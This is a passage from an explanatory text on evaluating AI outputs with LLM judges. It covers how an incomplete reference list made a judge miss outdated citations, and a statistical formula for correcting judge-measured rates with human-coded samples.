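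Giving the judge a reference list can also make it miss errors it would otherwise catch. Shah and colleagues gave judges a record of which standards had replaced which, with half the entries missing. Of 24 outdated citations whose entries were missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 when it had only the documents, but only one when it also had the record. A judge checking medical claims with an incomplete list of guideline updates could similarly accept outdated ones.

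If people code a sample of the replies, the team can correct the judge's total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978. Let *p* be the share of accurate claims that the judge records as confirmed, $q_1$ the chance that it recognises a real confirmation, and $q_0$ the chance that it recognises a failure to confirm. The corrected share is

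$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

One of their examples uses a judge that fails 10% of good answers and passes 30% of bad ones. If a system actually confirms 95% of accurate claims, this judge would record $0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.3=87\%$, so the measured false rejection rate would be 13% instead of 5%. The formula corrects the 87% to $(0.87+0.7-1)/(0.7+0.9-1)=95\%$.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that mistakes in the human codes used for the correction carry through to the corrected score. With a judge this poor, the correction would also take more work than coding all 460 replies by hand, because measuring $q_1$ precisely enough to estimate the 5% rate to within two points would alone require about 2,200 human-coded confirmations.
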